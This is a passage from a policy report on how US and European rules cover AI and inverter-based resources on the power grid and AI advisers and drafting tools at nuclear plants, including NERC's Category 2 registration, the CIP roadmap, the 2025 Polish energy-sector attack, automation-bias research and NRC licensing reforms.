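FERC and NERC have closed part of the gap, for plants that fall below the old threshold but are not on the distribution network. Clark (2026), in *Closing a 16 Percent Gap in Grid Oversight*, writes that about 29 gigawatts of inverter-based resources connected to the bulk power system were not subject to NERC standards. FERC told NERC in 2022 to find a way to register them.

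The result is a new class, Category 2, which covers owners and operators of inverter-based plants that have a combined capacity of at least 20 MVA and deliver power to a common connection point at 60 kilovolts or more. In the western grid, most of these plants are solar farms, certain types of wind farm and batteries, according to WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Registration Initiative* (2025).

Registration took effect on 15 May 2026. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) confirms that Category 2 companies had to comply with eight standards from that date. One applies only in Texas. The others require companies to give grid operators and planners data about their plants, maintain voltage, and submit any remedial action schemes to the review described earlier.

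None of the eight is a CIP standard, and the list also leaves out TOP-001, which contains the general duty to obey operating instructions. NERC (2025) selected the eight because they could apply to Category 2 without revision, so these omissions don't mean that NERC judged the missing standards unnecessary for small plants. Graftaas (2026), in *Upcoming Category 2 IBR Compliance Requirements*, expects the list to grow as NERC revises other standards.

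Even this short list could be a problem for a plant with a learned controller. Planners need a model of how the plant behaves, and retraining the controller might make that model wrong. The plant would then be supplying inaccurate data even though nobody had changed its equipment.

Another standard, PRC-029-1, requires inverter-based plants to stay connected through short disturbances in voltage and frequency, when the grid needs them. Its design requirements apply to larger plants from 1 October 2026 and to smaller ones from 1 January 2027. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026), some owners may miss these dates because too few qualified manufacturers and vendors are available to do the work, and enforcement staff have guidance on when to be lenient. The owner is legally responsible for complying but may depend on another company to change the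 equipment.

Category 2 doesn't affect Case E because home inverters have no common high-voltage connection point. Four thousand of them have the same capacity as a 20 MVA solar farm. The farm's owner must register, but an aggregator that controls 75 times as much capacity through home inverters does not have to.

FERC deals with resources on the distribution network mainly by having planners account for them. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes standards for modelling inverter-based resources, including small ones that together have a material effect on the bulk power system. Good models would help planners prepare for the sudden loss of Case E, but they would not require the aggregator to prevent it.

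### Rules that do reach home inverters

Other rules reach Case E through the inverter's design, its connection to the local network, or the aggregator's participation in a market.

| Rule | Who applies it | What it controls | What it leaves open in Case E |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1547 | States and utilities, as a condition of connection | How each inverter responds to abnormal voltage and frequency | How the whole fleet responds to one command |
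| UL 2941 | Manufacturers, or buyers and states that ask for it | Security testing of the device | Security and behaviour of the aggregator's AI |
| State connection rules | State commissions and utilities | Required functions, settings and communications | Usually the aggregator's own servers |
| FERC Order 2222 | Regional market operators | Aggregators' access to wholesale markets | Cyber security of the aggregator |

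IEEE 1547 is the main American standard for connecting small resources to a distribution network. Its 2018 edition requires inverters to ride through many disturbances and to have a standard interface for exchanging data and commands. This makes the fleet safer by giving each inverter some protection against abnormal grid conditions. But an ordinary command to charge is valid under the standard even if 300,000 other inverters have received the same one. The standard also leaves detailed security requirements to a separate guide, IEEE 1547.3.

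UL 2941 fills some of that gap. The safety testing company UL and a national laboratory developed it to test the security of inverters and similar devices. A certificate would give a regulator useful evidence about the device, but it wouldn't show whether the company sending commands had protected its own computers.

States can make such standards binding. California, for example, requires certain "smart inverter" functions before a home system may connect. In 2024, the national association of state utility commissioners and the Department of Energy published cyber security baselines for distribution systems and the resources connected to them, but these are voluntary unless a state adopts them. An aggregator operating in 20 states could face 20 sets of requirements, and an attacker could look for the weakest set.

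FERC's Order 2222, issued in 2020, requires the organisations that run regional wholesale markets to let aggregators compete in them. These organisations may not set the minimum size of an aggregation above 100 kilowatts, so 20 homes at 5 kilowatts each can be enough. The local utility can review which devices join, and market rules must let the utility override a dispatch that would endanger its network.

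Under the order, the market operator has a contract with the aggregator and data on the fleet's output. If Case E failed to deliver the power it had sold, the aggregator would normally face financial consequences. That gives it a reason to make the AI reliable in ordinary conditions, but less reason to spend money preventing a rare failure that would mainly harm everyone else connected to the grid. Some aggregators work only for a local utility, under a state programme, and never enter these markets.

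### NERC's roadmap for the security rules

In January 2026 NERC published its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap*, a review of whether the CIP standards still provide enough protection. NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) used for generation, transmission and balancing is now outside medium- and high-impact coverage. NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim was more cautious, saying that "a growing portion" is outside, as quoted by the American Public Power Association. Neither statement gives a percentage.

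The finding combines low-impact systems, which have some mandatory protection, with systems that have none. NERC puts aggregators, large electricity users and networked vehicle chargers in the second group. NERC also found that a large share of existing generation, and perhaps nearly all new generation, allows remote access, sometimes by companies not registered with it.

NERC started with a list of 34 risks, surveyed the industry in July 2025 and kept 22 for full assessment. Staff scored each one for likelihood, impact and existing protection. Objective data were often missing, and NERC describes the method as qualitative, so the scores can separate high risks from low ones but don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

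In one of NERC's hypothetical scenarios, which is close to Case E, an attacker takes over an aggregator's cloud platform and sends harmful commands to thousands of inverters. The grid's frequency swings until automatic equipment disconnects customers. An AI that misunderstood the grid could send similar commands without an attacker, but the roadmap is about security and doesn't assess that possibility.

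The proposals vary in strength:

| Subject | What NERC proposes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to low-impact systems | Begin work on a rule requiring multi-factor authentication, which asks users for more than a password | Near term |
| Links that use telephone companies' networks | Study the problem and draft a request for a standard on encryption and network security | Near term |
| Cloud services | Raise the existing standards project from medium to high priority | Near term |
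| Basic security of low-impact and other grid systems | Evaluate the remaining risk and consider extending the rules | Intermediate term |
| Category 2 plants | Assess the cyber risk and decide what minimum protection they need | Intermediate term |
| Aggregators and vehicle chargers | Continue to monitor them | Ongoing |

Texas RE (2026), another regional enforcement body, lists AI among the new risks that NERC had to consider under the roadmap's brief. The original list of risks therefore includes an attacker corrupting the training data of an autonomous voltage system. None of the recommendations is specific to AI.

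NERC assessed risks regardless of its jurisdiction, but its recommendations had to start from the powers it has. That is probably why it proposes a rule for remote access to low-impact systems but only monitoring for aggregators. Monitoring will have limited use unless aggregators are required to supply information about their fleets, suppliers and software.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

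On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers damaged control and communications equipment serving more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyber attacks, the farms continued to generate electricity, but the distribution operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely.

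The attackers had enough access to threaten generation as well, but CERT Polska reported that losing the output of all the affected farms would not have destabilised the Polish system at that time. The attack therefore supports NERC's view that someone can strike many small sites together, but it is not evidence that striking 30 of them could cause a blackout.

The same attackers tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them. More than seven months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents. The attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heat.

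Investigators concluded that the attackers reached the second plant through a private mobile data network. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack that had used this route. The finding supports NERC's advice to treat any third-party network as untrusted. CIP-012, the NERC standard on protecting data in transit, covers links between control centres but not links from a control centre to a power plant.

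It is less certain who was responsible. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the activity to a different group with moderate confidence. The weaknesses in the sites' defences are the same whichever group was responsible.

The affected Polish farms connect to the grid at 110 kilovolts. An American wind farm of 40 MVA connected at the same voltage would be in Category 2. Since May 2026 its owner would have had to supply data and help control voltage, but no CIP standard would have required the owner to protect the equipment that the attackers damaged.

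The attackers in Poland damaged equipment site by site, but in Case E, someone who took over the aggregator's software could reach every inverter from one place. The Polish farms kept generating under local control when the outside connection failed, and a home inverter could likewise return to a safe preset schedule if it lost contact with the aggregator. That safeguard would help if the AI stopped working, but not if it kept sending plausible, harmful commands.

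### How Europe regulates aggregators and manufacturers

Whether European Union law applies depends more on the company and the product than on the voltage of the connection. The NIS2 Directive of 2022, a general cyber security law, covers companies that provide aggregation, demand response or energy storage services. They must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The aggregator in Case E could therefore have security duties in Europe that it wouldn't have in the United States.

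NIS2 generally exempts small companies, based on their staff and finances. A software company with 40 employees and a turnover of €8 million might control 1,500 megawatts and still be below the limit. Governments can apply NIS2 to a small company if disrupting its service would have serious effects, but they first have to find out how much power it controls.

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will require manufacturers that sell connected products in the EU to design them securely and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027, but the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began in September 2026. The law is closer to UL 2941 than to the CIP standards, but unlike UL 2941 it is mandatory.

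Lithuania has gone further by restricting who may have remote control. Under its law, companies from countries it considers security threats, including China, may not remotely control solar, wind and storage installations above 100 kilowatts. This addresses the risk that a manufacturer will switch off its own equipment, which secure passwords and signed updates cannot prevent. But a 5- or 10-kilowatt home inverter is far below the threshold, so the law has the same weakness as the American rules when one company controls thousands of small devices together.

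The European laws apply to more of the companies in Case E, but they mostly concern security and do not limit how much power one AI model may move at once. The EU AI Act might add duties if a regulator treated the software as a safety component.

### Objections to federal rules

Steptoe reports that the Solar Energy Industries Association and the American Clean Power Association raised concerns about compliance costs when FERC considered registering Category 2 plants. Fixed costs are a larger burden for a 20-megawatt solar farm than for a 1,500-megawatt power station. NERC partly agrees, since it warns in its roadmap against adding requirements indiscriminately.

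Whether cost is a good objection in Case E depends on who would have to comply. If each of 300,000 homeowners had to do the paperwork for the new low-impact rules, at FERC's estimate of $14,938 each, the total would be an unreasonable $4.5 billion or so. If only the aggregator had to do it, the cost would be about 5 cents per inverter. Medium-impact protection would cost much more, but an aggregator could still spread that cost over a large fleet.

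Jurisdiction is a more serious obstacle. States approve the rules for connecting home equipment, and a national standard could miss differences among many local networks. A federal rule requiring homeowners to install particular inverters would directly regulate equipment on the distribution network, which Congress left to the states.

A rule for the aggregator would have a better legal basis. The Federal Power Act gives FERC reliability authority over users of the bulk power system as well as its owners and operators, and a company that sells 1,500 megawatts in a wholesale market is arguably a user. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld FERC's power to open wholesale markets to batteries on local networks, even where states objected. That decision supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because it dealt with market access rather than security standards.

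NERC could test this approach with a registration threshold based on how much power a company can control, perhaps starting at the 1,500 megawatts it already uses for control centres. A company might split its fleet between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, so the rule would need to count fleets with the same control software as one. The rule would still miss an aggregator that sells only to a local utility.

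It would be even harder to treat a manufacturer as a user of the grid if it can update the inverters' firmware but neither owns them nor sells their power. States can constrain it more directly by refusing to connect inverters that lack secure updates or a limit on how fast they respond to remote commands.

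## AI as an adviser, in non-safety systems and in the paperwork

Case E avoids the federal rules because its inverters are small and connect at low voltage. AI can also influence a nuclear plant or a large control centre without meeting the standards for safety software. It can advise the people in charge, control equipment that matters less to safety, or draft the documents that regulators use to judge a plant. A person normally approves the advice and the documents, so protection depends on how well that person checks them.

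### Advisers at nuclear plants

Most of the AI that nuclear companies have announced helps staff find documents. In November 2024 Atomic Canyon, which develops AI for the nuclear industry, announced an installation at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. This was reportedly the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*).

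In August 2026 the company and industry groups made a shared tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), available to the whole fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way to search massive amounts of documents. The release followed a six-month pilot, and early users included Constellation, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants. A Constellation executive said only that the company was "exploring how AI tools can help our employees" find and apply the industry's expertise. That statement doesn't establish that control-room crews rely on NIVA.

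These accounts describe a tool that works from documents and mention no link to plant equipment. A licensee would still need to confirm that there is none. NIVA is also planned to do more than search. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), an EPRI presentation at an NRC symposium, lists "decision support" among the project's aims. The slides carry a warning that every screenshot shows unverified output. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Atomic Canyon plans a restricted pilot of a troubleshooting module, which would suggest possible equipment failures and guide plant operators through technical questions step by step.

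Moving from search to diagnosis makes the AI's output harder to check. A reader can compare the page a search tool returns with the question, but confirming that a pump has a worn bearing may take as long as diagnosing the fault without the AI.

Argonne National Laboratory has tested an adviser in which a diagnostic program called PRO-AID looks for the fault, and a separate language model explains the result and answers operators' questions. This separation is a good idea because engineers can test the diagnosis without the language model. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that the system correctly identified a faulty sensor at a test facility for sodium-cooled reactor components. The engineers took this as evidence that people can trust the system in complex settings, but one sensor at a test facility is weak support for that.

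AI can also influence which problems people look at. Plants record everything from broken office chairs to leaking pipes in condition reports, and experienced staff spend tens of hours sorting them. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* puts the industry's cost for this work at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and describes MIRACLE, an Idaho National Laboratory tool that automates the handling of these reports. Suppose a plant writes 10,000 reports a year, 200 of them matter to safety, and the tool marks 5% of those 200 as minor. If staff read only the reports ranked highest, they would miss ten safety problems that no person had agreed to treat as minor.

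Buyers have had little independent evidence for comparing such products. In September 2025 the industry still lacked standard benchmarks for their quality and reliability, according to *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (Nuclear News, 2025). Atomic Canyon, a supplier, and Idaho National Laboratory agreed to develop some. The laboratory's involvement helps, but Atomic Canyon will still have a hand in designing tests for products like its own.

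### Advisers in grid control rooms

Grid operators have written about AI fairly cautiously. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, says that machine learning can give operators real-time recommendations and help them decide faster. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, described its early trials in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). PJM saw enormous potential in AI but expected it would take time to realise.

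*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of transmission and distribution companies, describes a pilot by California's grid operator of an assistant called Genie. Staff normally read through large numbers of outage reports, often under time pressure, to work out how each outage affects the grid. Genie uses a language model, other machine learning and fixed rules to pick out the important details, match them with weather and equipment data, and summarise the result in ordinary language.

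Genie advises on which outages to schedule and when, so if its summary left out one of two lines serving the same city, a dispatcher might approve maintenance on the other. The dispatcher could catch the omission by checking the original reports, but the tool is meant to reduce the time spent reading them.

NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024. It presents these tools mainly as support for system operators, not replacements. The paper is not binding, so the enforceable limit is still the requirement for certified operators. An AI adviser with a login to the dispatch system would also raise the CIP-004 access questions described earlier.

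Stewart and colleagues propose judging each use of AI by what would happen if it failed. They ask how often the AI is available, how accurate it is and how quickly it responds. If a tool for locating faults is wrong, a crew may dig in the wrong place. If an outage management system fails, customers may wait longer for their power. An AI that operates protective equipment could cause cascading outages. They think such uses may need conventional fallbacks and manual control, while customer energy reports can tolerate more automation.

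The operational risks in the study include operators who no longer understand why the AI made a decision, staff who stop checking the system by hand, and models that fail when grid conditions change. Another is that several AI systems could respond to the same event together and destabilise the grid's frequency or voltage. The study found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and no standard way to test whether a model is safe to use under all conditions. Its framework is useful for deciding where to put safeguards, but a company still has to supply its own failure rates.

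### Control in non-safety systems

There is much less public evidence of AI controlling equipment than of AI giving advice. The announced uses at US nuclear plants involve searching, sorting and diagnosis. The closest evidence for the controller in Case B is still the experiments on simulated reactors described earlier.

Stewart and colleagues give one example of closed-loop control on a grid, in which software acts on its own findings. The utility Entergy Louisiana uses smart meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are close to failure. The system reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of lost service by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems.

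The example is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The researchers don't explain how anyone counted the avoided outages. They also group together predicting failures, replacing transformers, sending crews and switching power between lines. A learned model may make the predictions while conventional automation operates the switches, in which case the AI would have much less authority than "closed-loop" implies.

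The other uses are further from operation:

| Use | Evidence so far | What it would control |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting failures and rerouting power in Louisiana | In use, with reported results | Equipment on the local distribution network |
| AI inside smart meters | A supplier plans to add the hardware; the uses are described as potential | Local voltage, and coordination with small energy resources |
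| Learned control of generators and batteries | Research | Output across a grid area or a small local network |
| AI that changes protection settings in real time | A commercial product category, with no results reported in the Idaho study | How relays and other equipment respond to disturbances |
| Feedwater or power control at a reactor (Case B) | Simulations | Non-safety equipment that can upset the reactor |

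The Louisiana system works on the distribution network, where NERC's standards generally do not apply. One example can't establish a trend, but companies have reason to start there because a mistake affects fewer customers and they don't have to fit the AI into rules written for a large control centre. Success there would not show that the same model could safely dispatch power plants.

Stewart and colleagues describe a more cautious design, in which a neural network proposes an action and a separate calculation checks that it obeys the laws of physics and the grid's limits. If the network proposed sending 550 megawatts down a line that can carry 500, the calculation would reject the proposal. It would accept 450 megawatts even if the network had produced that figure for a bad reason. The check therefore limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't show that the decision was right.

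### Drafting safety documents

The Department of Energy (DOE) can authorise some reactor demonstrations itself, but a company that wants to sell power commercially generally needs an NRC licence, and the two agencies use different document formats. In March 2026 DOE announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the NRC's format (Department of Energy, 2026). The tool produced 208 pages in one day, work that DOE said typically takes a team four to six weeks.

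FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* makes the achievement sound larger by calling the document a licence application. It was chapter 5 of one, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The tool also started from an existing safety analysis. The demonstration is therefore evidence that AI can reorganise technical material quickly, but little evidence that it can work out whether a new reactor is safe.

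An expert then reviewed the output for accuracy, consistency and missing information. DOE reported that the output showed quality, rigour and depth, and that the tool had identified gaps in its own information. The announcement does not include the number of errors or the time the expert spent. At 15 minutes a page, a careful review would take 52 hours, so a fair comparison would include a week or more of review.

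Two smaller tests in Idaho looked at power uprates, licence changes that let a reactor run at higher power. *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* (2025) covers five uses, and an expert concluded that a language model could produce the technical information an application needs "in certain instances". *Use of AI for Interpreting Technical Specifications for Power Uprates* (2025) examines how such a model could help draft an amendment request and the types of failure that occur. The first test's limited conclusion is a better guide to what the technology can do than the 208 pages, because it allows for the instances that didn't work.

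Guerra and Khlaaf criticised this use of AI before the demonstration, in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). They argue that the government is promoting unproven technology to speed up approvals while setting deadlines that could push regulators to depart from safety processes. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* draws on their work and calls for a federal ban on generative AI in permitting wherever safety is at stake. It cites evidence that language models state false information and overgeneralise scientific findings, and warns that even a tiny error could compromise a safety threshold.

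Some of that evidence only partly applies here. *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, one of the cited studies, tests short questions that models answer from memory. Gordian worked from the source document, which should make invented facts less likely and easier to find. A complete ban would also prevent engineers from using a language model to look for missing sections, a task where a false alarm does little harm.

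Guerra's argument about the process is harder to answer. She and Khlaaf both support nuclear energy. In the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, she says "it's safe because we make it safe", partly through the time people spend on licensing and learning from failures. An engineer may discover that two assumptions conflict while writing a safety analysis, but a reviewer who receives a fluent draft has less reason to rebuild the reasoning and may notice only the errors visible on the page.

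The government's main answer to such concerns is human review. DOE says that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". FedScoop reported that Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium in March 2026 that subject matter experts are present throughout and that "we're always validating". He was describing the use of AI in general, not replying to Guerra and Khlaaf. His statement shows that the NRC recognises the need for checks, but it doesn't show how many mistakes those checks catch.

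This matters more in a longer document. Suppose one page in 50 of an AI draft contains a serious error. The 208-page chapter would have about four errors, and a 5,000-page application would have 100. Reviewers who caught 90% of them would leave ten in the application. Human authors make mistakes too, so regulators need to know how many errors remain after review in both AI-drafted and human-written documents.

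DOE's team also plans an AI agent that would check drafts against NRC guidance before submission. The agent could be good at finding missing sections, but it would be a poor substitute for an independent engineer, because a model tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, as Kim and colleagues found in the experiments described earlier. A study DOE cites suggests AI could cut drafting and regulatory review time by up to half. If the applicant and the regulator used similar models, both could miss the same error.

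Federal law makes a company responsible for the information it gives the NRC. Under section 50.9 of Title 10, that information must be complete and accurate in all material respects, even if an AI drafted it. Oversight is weaker for documents that the NRC doesn't review in advance. If an AI drafts the evaluation that lets a plant change its own equipment under section 50.59, an employee's review may be the only check before installation.

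### Whether human approval limits the software

Human approval limits an AI adviser only if the approver would notice a bad suggestion and has the time and authority to reject it. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 suggestions a year and ten are wrong. An operator who checks every suggestion and catches 90% of the errors lets one through, while an operator who checks only a fifth of the suggestions, equally carefully, lets about eight through.

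Suppose the developer makes the adviser ten times more accurate, so only one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong. The operator who checks one in five would let an error through in about four years out of five. That is close to the result for the less accurate adviser with careful checking, so casual checking would cancel most of the improvement. Casual checking would also be a natural response, because the operator could go a whole year without finding an error.

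Experiments on simpler automated aids have found this kind of reliance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that alerted them to most of the important events. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students working without it. The aid also gave some wrong instructions. Of the 40 students who used it, 39 followed wrong instructions, although their gauges were correct.

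*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) used a task closer to control-room work. Its 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded which readings each person checked before accepting a diagnosis, then had the aid give a false one. Participants generally checked too few readings to confirm the advice, and those who followed the false diagnosis had checked especially few. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, but some risk remained.

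Legal responsibility may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors, but pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer mistakes. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so asking operators afterwards whether they checked the AI's advice is an unreliable test.

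None of these experiments used licensed reactor crews, who work in teams, follow written procedures and train regularly in simulators, and so should be less easily misled. At Turkey Point, even the slowest crew started the missing emergency equipment in time. But the instruments show when a pump fails to start, whereas a crew given a plausible wrong diagnosis can misread the instruments as confirming it. Experienced staff have also trusted faulty systems in practice, as the FirstEnergy operator did in 2003.

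NRC staff warned that plant operators could lose skill by relying on AI. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will deskill regulators and researchers too. Regulators would then be worse at checking AI-drafted documents.

### Judging Case C

The present rules allow more forms of Case C, the AI that advises control-room staff, than of any other nuclear case. A version that finds the right procedure and displays the original text is easy to defend. A version that diagnoses faults during normal operation is reasonable if it shows which readings support its answer and the crew can check those readings on independent displays. The plant should not depend on the AI's advice during a fast accident, when the crew has only a minute or two, because there may be no time to reject it.

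Before using the diagnostic version, the plant could test whether its crews catch bad advice by putting deliberate errors into simulator exercises without telling crews which advice is false. To show with 95% confidence that crews catch at least 90% of errors like these, it would need 29 independent trials in a row without a miss. The errors should be plausible, since an instruction to open a valve that doesn't exist would test very little. Crews also need regular exercises with the adviser switched off.

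A passed test describes the crews at that time, and their habits may change. Several signs would suggest that the adviser has in practice become the decision-maker:

- Operators act on suggestions faster than anyone could read the supporting data.
- They have to explain in writing why they rejected advice, but not why they accepted it.
- The plant removes an alarm, a procedure step or a member of staff because the AI covers the same job.
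- Work stops when the AI is unavailable, even though the old displays and procedures still work.
- Nobody looks at the reports or alarms that the AI ranks as unimportant.
- Crews catch fewer of the deliberate errors than they did when the plant introduced the tool.

Operators who accept 99% of an AI adviser's suggestions may be careless, or the adviser may be right 99% of the time. Plant staff can tell which by counting how many of the wrong suggestions the operators accepted.

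If several of these signs appear, the licensee should reconsider its original classification of the software, even if it hasn't changed. The evidence would be in the plant's logs and simulator records, so someone at the plant has to be responsible for checking them.

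## Pressure to loosen the rules, and pressure to tighten them

The rules are changing while plant owners and utilities are still working out what AI may do under the current ones. The strongest push is for faster reactor licensing, and its supporters often cite the electricity that AI data centres need. Few of the resulting changes mention control software, but several would affect it because they alter who judges a modification and how much of it the NRC sees beforehand.

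### Electricity for data centres

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. The increase would take the full output of roughly 17 to 46 large reactors. NERC's 2025 long-term assessment forecast that summer peak demand would grow by 224,000 megawatts over ten years, mostly because of data centres. Such forecasts are uncertain, partly because developers may ask several utilities to connect the same project.

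The White House has cited this demand as a reason to change the NRC. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, lists artificial intelligence among the energy-intensive industries that nuclear power could supply. The administration gave a similar reason for proposing to cut the agency's budget. According to an opinion piece in Fierce Network by Stephen Saunders, a critic of the cuts, it blamed the NRC's "outdated and overly risk-averse" approach for holding back reactors that such industries need. The agency has been less specific. When it announced its main licensing proposal, the NRC (2026) quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that its regulations had not kept pace with new technologies and "our energy needs".

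Faster licensing can do little to meet demand in 2028, because a large reactor takes years to build. It could help sooner at existing plants, where owners want to raise output or replace ageing equipment. Limerick's digital upgrade spent more than three years in review, so the complaint about delay has some substance. The demand figures are a reason to decide faster, but not to accept weaker protection against software faults, which can also cut supply by shutting a plant down needlessly.

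### The orders behind the new rules

Trump signed four executive orders in May 2025 aimed at quadrupling nuclear power by 2050, according to E&E News' *NRC seeks new path from safety review to reactor license*. One of them, Executive Order 14300, calls for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance, and for fixed deadlines on licensing decisions, including 18 months for a new reactor.

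An executive order can direct an agency but cannot amend its regulations. To change them, the NRC normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue a final rule. A separate order from February 2025 brought independent agencies' rules under White House review, which is one reason critics question how independent the NRC still is.

Congress had already asked for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with bipartisan support. The Act required the NRC to work more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Neither the Act nor the order removes the agency's legal duty to ensure adequate protection of the public.

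The order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for final rules. By 1 September the NRC already expected to miss it for the rules that matter most here, according to the dates collected by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The changes have reached different stages:

| Change | Stage | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More flexible mandatory hearings on reactor licences | In force | Since 15 May 2026 |
| Reuse of Energy and Defense Department reactor data | Final rule | Announced 22 October 2026 |
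| Faster hearings in contested cases | Final rule | For proceedings announced from 3 December 2026 |
| New security requirements, including cyber security | Proposed | Final rule planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Part 57, for microreactors | Proposed | Final rule planned for 26 January 2027 |
| The package of 17 licensing measures | Proposed | Final rule planned for 26 February 2027 |
| A separate set of rules for AI in safety systems | Only advocated | None |
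| A ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting | Only advocated | None |

The first change, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), concerns the hearings required for new reactors even when nobody objects. The rule does not affect an operating plant that wants to replace its software.

### The July 2026 licensing proposal

The NRC released its largest proposal on 1 July 2026. It combines 17 measures in 553 pages and covers nearly every stage of a plant's life, from construction to decommissioning. The NRC estimates that it would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion in total before discounting. The comment period opened with publication on 16 July and closed on 31 August.

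None of the 17 measures concerns software diversity or common-cause failure. The proposal therefore leaves the 2023 policy unchanged, and an applicant with a digital protection system would still have to address a shared software defect. The proposal would affect software indirectly, through quality assurance, change control and the design criteria.

Supporters mainly object to the reliance on exemptions. A company whose design doesn't fit an existing requirement often has to ask the NRC for an exemption, and POWER reported that Nieh called exemptions inefficient and unpredictable. Most of the measures instead add an optional route beside the existing one. This is reasonable for rules written around large water-cooled reactors, but reviewers will have to understand more routes.

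Appendix B, the binding quality assurance rules, dates from 1970 and doesn't explicitly address software. The proposal would add an alternative, Appendix T, based on an international standard for nuclear suppliers. Only applicants copying a plant already built and operated could use it, and they could not change the design or classification of the equipment in the original plant's licensing basis.

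Appendix T would partly tighten the rules for software. An applicant would have to document and control safety software throughout its life and follow an appropriate software engineering standard, expectations that now appear mostly in guidance. But the NRC might stop inspecting suppliers to the repeat plants, because it would have checked their work for the first one. That makes sense for a supplier whose product hasn't changed, though the repeat plants would also have any software defect that the first review missed, and a D3 assessment considers only one plant at a time.

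The eligibility conditions would be awkward for Case A, the learned model that decides when to shut a reactor down. If the supplier retrained the model for the second plant, the applicant would struggle to argue that the design was unchanged.

**Change control.** The proposal would let licensees use risk calculations for the first two tests in section 50.59 and would loosen the eighth test, which covers methods of safety analysis. At present, a licensee may switch to a different method on its own authority only if the NRC has already approved that method for the same use. It may also alter part of its existing method if the results stay conservative or essentially the same. Under the proposal, a licensee could adopt a new method if the NRC had approved the licensee's programme for checking such methods and the new method passed the checks.

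The NRC argues that better simulations now exist and that the present rule discourages plants from using them. It cites the Food and Drug Administration, which has issued guidance on judging the credibility of models. The new freedom covers software that analyses a plant, not software that controls one, but analysis software can affect control software. In Case A, discussed earlier, operators who took 60 seconds to respond to an alarm were too late, because the pressure reached its limit at 120 seconds. If a new simulation showed the pressure reaching its limit at 130 seconds, the same operators would become an acceptable backup, although nothing in the plant had changed. The new figure might well be more accurate, but the NRC would have reviewed the licensee's checking programme and not necessarily the simulation that produced the figure.

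Another measure would apply to reactors built in factories under a manufacturing licence. If the NRC approved a change to the manufacturer's licence, plants with that reactor could make the same change without separate amendments, provided they added nothing that needed one. If a manufacturer updated the trip software for 40 microreactors, the NRC would review the update once instead of 40 times, but any error it missed could reach all 40. This is still hypothetical because, according to POWER, the NRC has not yet issued a manufacturing licence under Part 52, one of its current licensing frameworks.

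The proposal would also relax control over changes to designs that the NRC has certified in advance. It draws on the construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, which needed nearly 200 licence amendments, some for changes as minor as edits to a bibliography. Changes to more of the design descriptions would go through tests like those in section 50.59, and only changes that failed a test would need NRC approval. The NRC would also stop weighing the loss of standardisation when a licensee asks to depart from the certified design. Less standardisation makes plants less likely to share a software defect, but it also means operators learn less from failures at other plants.

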